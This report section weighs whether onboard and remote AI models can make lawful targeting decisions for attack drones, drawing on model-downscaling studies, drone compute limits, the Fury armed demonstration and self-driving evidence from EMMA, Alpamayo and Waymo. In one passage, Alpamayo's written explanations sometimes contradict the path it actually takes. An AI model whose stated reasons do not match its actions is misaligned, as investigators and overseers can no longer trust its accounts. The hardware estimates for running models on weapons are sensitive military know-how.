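The exam questions had no pictures either. In *Downscaling Intelligence*, Endo and Yeung-Levy (2025) studied how shrinking a model affects its vision. They built vision-language models around language models of four sizes, from 8 billion weights down to 0.6 billion, using the same type of image encoder and the same training data for all of them.

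Performance fell most on tasks that depend mainly on vision rather than on the language model's own knowledge. From the largest model to the smallest, it fell by 48 per cent at locating the object a phrase describes and by 38 per cent at judging how similar pictures look. Scores on science knowledge and general questions about pictures changed much less.

Endo and Yeung-Levy then split the work between two models. The first described the parts of the picture relevant to the question, and the second reasoned to an answer from that description alone. Shrinking only the first model lowered accuracy by 15 points on tasks like those in its training and by 7 points on an unfamiliar test. Shrinking only the second lowered accuracy by about as much.

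This matters for weapons because faulty perception was already the largest cause of failure when Guo and colleagues tested much bigger models on hidden and implied details. Moving to an onboard model may therefore weaken the ability that most needs to improve. It is unclear by how much, because a drone does not need a model as small as 0.6 billion weights, and the experiment did not compare the 8-billion-weight model with a frontier one.

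Training can recover some of the loss. Endo and Yeung-Levy taught small models to pick out the visual details each question required. The smaller version of their system did better across a wide range of tasks than an earlier two-part system whose describing model was about twelve times larger. Training on the right pictures also helps, as Wu and colleagues found with drone pictures and a model of 8 billion weights.

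### Larger vehicles and newer chips

Weapons larger than a small drone can carry more powerful computers. According to NVIDIA, the AGX Orin has 64 GB of memory and 205 GB per second of memory bandwidth, and the newer AGX Thor has 128 GB and 273 GB per second. On the Thor, the model in the earlier example could generate up to 68 tokens a second and finish its 500 tokens in about 7 seconds.

The Thor could also hold a model with 100 billion weights, which would take up 50 GB at 4 bits each. But it would generate at most 5.5 tokens a second, so the same reasoning would take a minute and a half. Some large models are faster because they use only a fraction of their weights for each token. If a model of this size used a tenth of them, the limit would rise to 55 tokens a second, although all the weights would still have to fit in memory.

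A ship or an armoured vehicle could carry much more computing power than this. For a drone that blows itself up, cost matters as well as weight, because the army loses the computer in every attack. The modules in the Zaporizhzhia drones cost a few hundred dollars each.

Small computers are improving too. The Jetson Orin Nano 2 will ship in the first half of 2027 with a bandwidth of 120 GB per second, according to JetsonHacks' *Jetson Orin Nano 2* (2026). Nvidia says that it runs such models twice as fast as its predecessor, and that it can match the predecessor's performance on 15 watts instead of 25. But by the bandwidth rule, the new board can run the 8-billion-weight model at 4 bits at no more than 30 tokens a second, which is only 1.6 times the speed Nvidia measured on the old board.

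More bandwidth does not always make a model run faster either. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models with 7 to 8 billion weights on data-centre chips. The modest L4 reached about 81 per cent of its maximum bandwidth, while the much faster H100 reached only 27 per cent. The study attributed the H100's shortfall to delays in sending it instructions, which better software might reduce.

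Better small models could matter more than better chips. Deepu Talla, who runs Nvidia's robotics business, told Electronic Design that small and medium models have reached the accuracy of last year's largest ones. If so, an onboard model might soon match the frontier scores of 2026. But Talla sells the chips, and the article includes no test results. He also said these compact models have 5 to 30 billion weights, and 30 billion would need 15 GB at 4 bits, nearly twice the new module's memory. Given what Endo and Yeung-Levy found, small models might also catch up on written questions well before pictures.

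### Large models that direct weapons from a distance

While a radio link works, the large model can run elsewhere and send orders to the weapon. Scout AI, an American start-up, has demonstrated such a system, called Fury. In a press release, Scout AI (2026) says that a commander stated an objective in ordinary language and Fury turned it into coordinated actions by a ground vehicle and several drones in central California. According to TechSpot, the vehicle drove to its position and launched the drones, and one of them destroyed an unarmed truck with an explosive charge, without human intervention during the attack.

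TechEBlog reports that a model with more than 100 billion weights received the commander's order and assigned jobs to models of about 10 billion weights on the machines. These are vision-language-action models, which turn video and a written instruction into commands for a robot, according to Uncrewed Systems Technology's *Swarm control*. New Atlas contrasts them with older systems, which mostly follow mission plans that programmers wrote in advance.

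Fury is the clearest public example of large models directing an armed attack, and it shows that they can turn an order into movements by real machines. It barely tests the battlefield understanding objection, because the commander had already chosen the target, the truck was there to be destroyed, and the published accounts mention no bystanders, decoys or people trying to surrender. One successful demonstration by the company that sells the system also doesn't provide an error rate.

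Frontier models can influence a weapon without controlling it. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had disrupted a Russian group that was using Claude to develop an autonomous swarm of attack drones (The Insider, *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation*, 2026). The group used the model to write and test software. A frontier model may write better targeting code than the group's own programmers could, but the finished drone runs the code, not the model, so it can't draw on whatever common sense Claude has.

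If a drone's link can carry video to a model in a data centre, it can usually carry it to an operator, who could make the decision instead. The remote model's advantage would be handling many more drones at once. When the link fails, neither can help, so the army must have decided beforehand whether the drone will hold fire or continue with its onboard model.

If the drone continues its mission after losing its link, it depends on the onboard model alone. An army that has tested the whole system only with a working link will not know that model's error rate. Combat may not reveal it either. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when drones fly jammed missions behind enemy lines, nobody can verify what they saw or targeted, even after the strike.

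## What self-driving cars show about rare situations

Driverless taxis provide the best civilian evidence of how machines deal with people in public places. They detect pedestrians, predict what each will do next and choose movements that can kill. Their operators in the United States must report crashes to the government, but no army publishes anything similar about its weapons.

Driving also has a long tail of situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter, such as a ladder lying across a freeway or a police officer waving cars through a red light. Engineers can't list all such cases in advance.

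### Language models that drive

Older driving software uses separate programs to detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path. Engineers decide beforehand what these programs pass to one another, so a detector with no category for ladders may pass on little about one. Some companies now try to fill such gaps with foundation models, large networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. A model trained on web data has at least some information about ladders.

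An early case came from Waymo, Google's sister company, which runs driverless taxis. *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) adapted a small version of Google's Gemini to driving. The model receives camera pictures, a route instruction such as "turn left" and the car's recent positions. It returns coordinates for the car's path over the next few seconds, written as text. Before giving the coordinates, it can write out which objects matter, what they are doing and what the car should do.

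The researchers compared each planned path with the one the recorded car took. EMMA's best version was off by 0.543 metres five seconds ahead, 13.5 per cent less than the best earlier system. Having the model write out its reasons before planning a path improved planning by 6.7 per cent. Most of that gain came from naming the important objects and choosing a general course of action. Describing what the important road users were doing and seemed to intend added only one percentage point.

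These are averages over all kinds of driving, and the evidence on rare cases is thinner. In one test, EMMA and people judged from pictures whether a lane was temporarily blocked, and the people could answer "unsure". EMMA did better than people when "unsure" counted as a mistake. When the researchers left out the pictures people were unsure about, EMMA's first version did worse than people, though longer training on road layouts improved it. The paper also shows EMMA planning a path round a ladder and slowing for a squirrel, although nobody had trained it to detect squirrels. The researchers picked these examples, so the examples don't show how often EMMA gets such things right.

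Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo reasons in words before it steers. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that the company trained it on 700,000 video segments with short explanations that link something visible to a driving decision. A second network turns the pictures and the reasoning into a path. On difficult cases, the best of six proposed paths was off by an average of 0.868 metres over six seconds, compared with 0.994 metres for a version trained only on paths. The improvement was 12 per cent on these cases and about 5 per cent on ordinary driving, so reasoning in words seems to help most in unusual situations.

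In 75 difficult simulated scenes, Alpamayo left the road 11 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for the version without reasoning. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4 to 3 per cent with reasoning, or from about three scenes to two, which could easily be chance. The simulated traffic followed recorded paths, so it did not react to the car.

The model's explanation does not always match its steering. When Nvidia rewarded the model only for good explanations, the explanations improved, but the share of paths that agreed with them fell from 62 to 53 per cent. Adding a reward for agreement raised that share to 85 per cent. In the other 15 per cent, the path contradicted the explanation or the checking program could not interpret it. An investigator who read the explanation after an accident, or after an attack by a weapon built the same way, might find a reason that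 the machine had not acted on.

Neither published model drives the public around on its own. Hwang and colleagues listed several obstacles to using EMMA in real cars: it took in at most four frames, could not use laser or radar, and was slow. A faster variant produced three plans a second, partly by leaving out the written reasoning. Nvidia tested Alpamayo-R1 in a car on city streets, where it produced a plan in 99 milliseconds. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that the 10-billion-weight version is for researchers, and that Nvidia's full driving system adds a separate safety evaluator and conventional driving software. TechSpot names the Mercedes-Benz CLA as the first passenger car to feature Alpamayo, with "Level 2++" driver assistance, which a human driver has to supervise.

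### Waymo's safety record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Its taxis had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95 per cent fewer than the about 58 that human drivers would have had.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
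|---|---|---|
| With another vehicle at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

Waymo's figures include crashes that were somebody else's fault. The human figures come from police records in the same counties, exclude freeways, and are weighted towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Waymo adjusts them upwards because drivers fail to report an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower.

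The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a similar advantage in its own study. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over about 50 million miles, and 4.06 for human drivers. Austin was the exception, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026).

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American pressure group, objects to Waymo's comparison that the company has covered only a tiny fraction of the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive in a year (thevergetoday.pages.dev, *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, 2026). That fraction doesn't matter much for injuries, because the reliability of a crash rate depends on how many crashes and miles it is based on, not on how much everyone else drives.

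The group also objects that Waymo's cars often travel empty, with nobody inside to be hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of the cars' miles in California are empty. This can explain only part of the difference. Empty cars can still injure pedestrians, and even if half of all Waymo's miles were empty and an empty car could never be in an injury crash, the rate for the other half would be 1.34 per million miles, still 64 per cent below the human rate.

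A better reason for caution is that the crash figures for human drivers include people who were drunk, tired or distracted. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, reports that alcohol plays a part in 41 per cent of fatal crashes in the United States. Some of Waymo's advantage therefore comes from eliminating drunk driving, which doesn't require the car to understand a scene. Arkin makes the same kind of argument for robots that feel no fear or anger. Removing these human weaknesses saves lives, but it is not evidence that the machine judges situations better than an alert person.

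### Stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be about to cross. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo found that its cars might slow down or stop for a bus and then keep going.

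The worst trouble was in Austin, where the school district documented 19 cases and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children were travelling to and from school, according to a message to the company from Tanya Topka, who directed the agency's defect investigations. Waymo declined. It had updated its software on 17 November and believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers did. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* reported that the district had counted 20 cases by early December. Waymo then recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update.

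On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin again passed a school bus that was picking up children, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car was coming towards the bus and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. Nobody was hurt. The board is also investigating a case from two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route.

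The car stopped and asked when it was unsure, which is much of what researchers want from a machine. A person then made the mistake. But a learner driver can pick up the school bus rule from one sentence in a handbook, while Waymo's cars had driven well over 100 million miles and still did not follow it reliably. The people driving the other five vehicles also broke the rule, but they probably knew it. Schieman drew a similar contrast between soldiers, who nearly always understand the law they break, and a network that may have learned only something close to it.

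Waymo's safety chief said in Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) that none of the incidents involved a collision. They therefore add nothing to the injury rates, and someone who read only those rates would not learn that the fault existed. People found out about it because the buses carry cameras and the school district complained.

### How many trials a rare failure takes

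Suppose a machine fails in a share *p* of cases. Its chance of getting through *n* independent cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of *p* with 95 per cent confidence, testers need enough cases to push that chance down to 5 per cent:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Solved for *p*, it becomes the 3/*n* rule that gave the figure of 6,000 civilians for the drone watching the town.

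Kalra and Paddock applied this to road deaths. Americans were dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a single death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles if that rate was close to the human one.

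Waymo has now driven almost 275 million miles, but the rule applies only if nobody has died. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a separate result on deaths.

An army that wanted to show that its weapon attacks a protected person in fewer than 1 in 10,000 decisions would need 30,000 decisions in a row without an error, or about 47,000 with one error. Even a weapon that was wrong only once in 100,000 decisions would have about a one in four chance of making at least one error in 30,000 and failing the error-free test.

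The decisions also have to be representative, which is harder than collecting a large number of them. Thirty thousand frames of the same street are not 30,000 independent cases, and scenes from one war may leave out situations that are common in the next. A strict test of a weapon would also have to start again whenever an update might have changed its decisions. Waymo combines miles driven with many versions of its software, but that is reasonable for measuring the effect of the whole service.

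Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove cars safe before their release, and Waymo collected much of its evidence while carrying passengers. There is a case for this with cars. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) notes that cars allowed onto the roads early might improve faster and so save more lives overall. Measuring a weapon's error rate in the same way would mean letting it attack people.

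### From city streets to combat

A self-driving taxi can usually stop when its software is uncertain, although stopping in traffic is hazardous too. It can also request help, as the one in Austin did. A drone with jammed communications can't request help, and holding fire may leave soldiers exposed.

Waymo's cars also work only in areas the company has chosen, on roads that governments have marked clearly. Lanes have painted lines, and a school bus has flashing lights to show when children are boarding. Pedestrians want drivers to notice them, and other drivers brake to avoid a crash even when the taxi is at fault. Suchman's point about assembly-line robots, whose surroundings engineers arrange to suit them, partly applies to these cars. In war, however, people hide, and some of them study an autonomous weapon to find ways to deceive it.

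A self-driving taxi comes back with its recordings, so the company usually finds out whether it hit someone, but an army may never learn whom an attack drone killed because the drone destroys its own camera in the strike.

The largest difference is that a car should avoid hitting anyone, while an autonomous weapon has to identify which people the law allows it to kill. When a car passes the child crouching by the road, it has to predict whether he might run out, but it does not matter whether he is playing or burying a bomb. Waymo's 93 per cent reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians is impressive evidence that machines can detect people and predict their movements, but it is no evidence that they can identify lawful targets.

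Some differences favour weapons. A driverless taxi has to deal with whatever turns up in a crowded street, often within a second. A commander can send a weapon to hunt warships in open water or tanks on ground that civilians have left, and can choose the hour. Fewer kinds of rare situation arise in such places, and representative test scenes are easier to collect. A drone can sometimes watch for several minutes before acting, and it can abandon its mission without stranding a passenger in traffic. So the success of driverless cars is fairly encouraging for weapons with such narrow missions, but much less so for a weapon that patrols a town.

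### Whether driving needed general common sense

Waymo's cars had a good safety record before EMMA appeared. A study led by the insurer Swiss Re, published earlier in 2024, found that over 3.8 million miles they had 76 per cent fewer property damage claims than human drivers, and no injury claims. The cars evidently did not need a general language model steering them to achieve this.

EMMA's results give a rough measure of what general knowledge adds. On a public set of driving scenes, a version that started from Gemini's weights had an average path error of 0.32 metres, against 0.37 for the same network started from random numbers. Further training on Waymo's own driving data reduced the error to 0.29, so more driving data also helped. The test probably understates the value of general knowledge in rare situations, because a program can solve many of the scenes just by continuing the car's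 previous movement.

Waymo's service also relies on people for some common sense. Remote staff help the cars interpret unusual scenes, which Waymo says is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. Its crash rates therefore reflect the combined performance of the software and the staff.

Driving is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that machines need general common sense before they can act safely among people. Long exposure to one kind of task can replace much of that common sense, at least when the task is to avoid harming anyone. Critics of autonomous weapons can accept this and still ask where a weapon would get experience equivalent to 271 million miles of driving, since an army cannot practise in the next war before it starts. A general model might make up for some of the missing practice. Nvidia hopes it will do so in driving, and measured an improvement of about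 13 centimetres on difficult cases.
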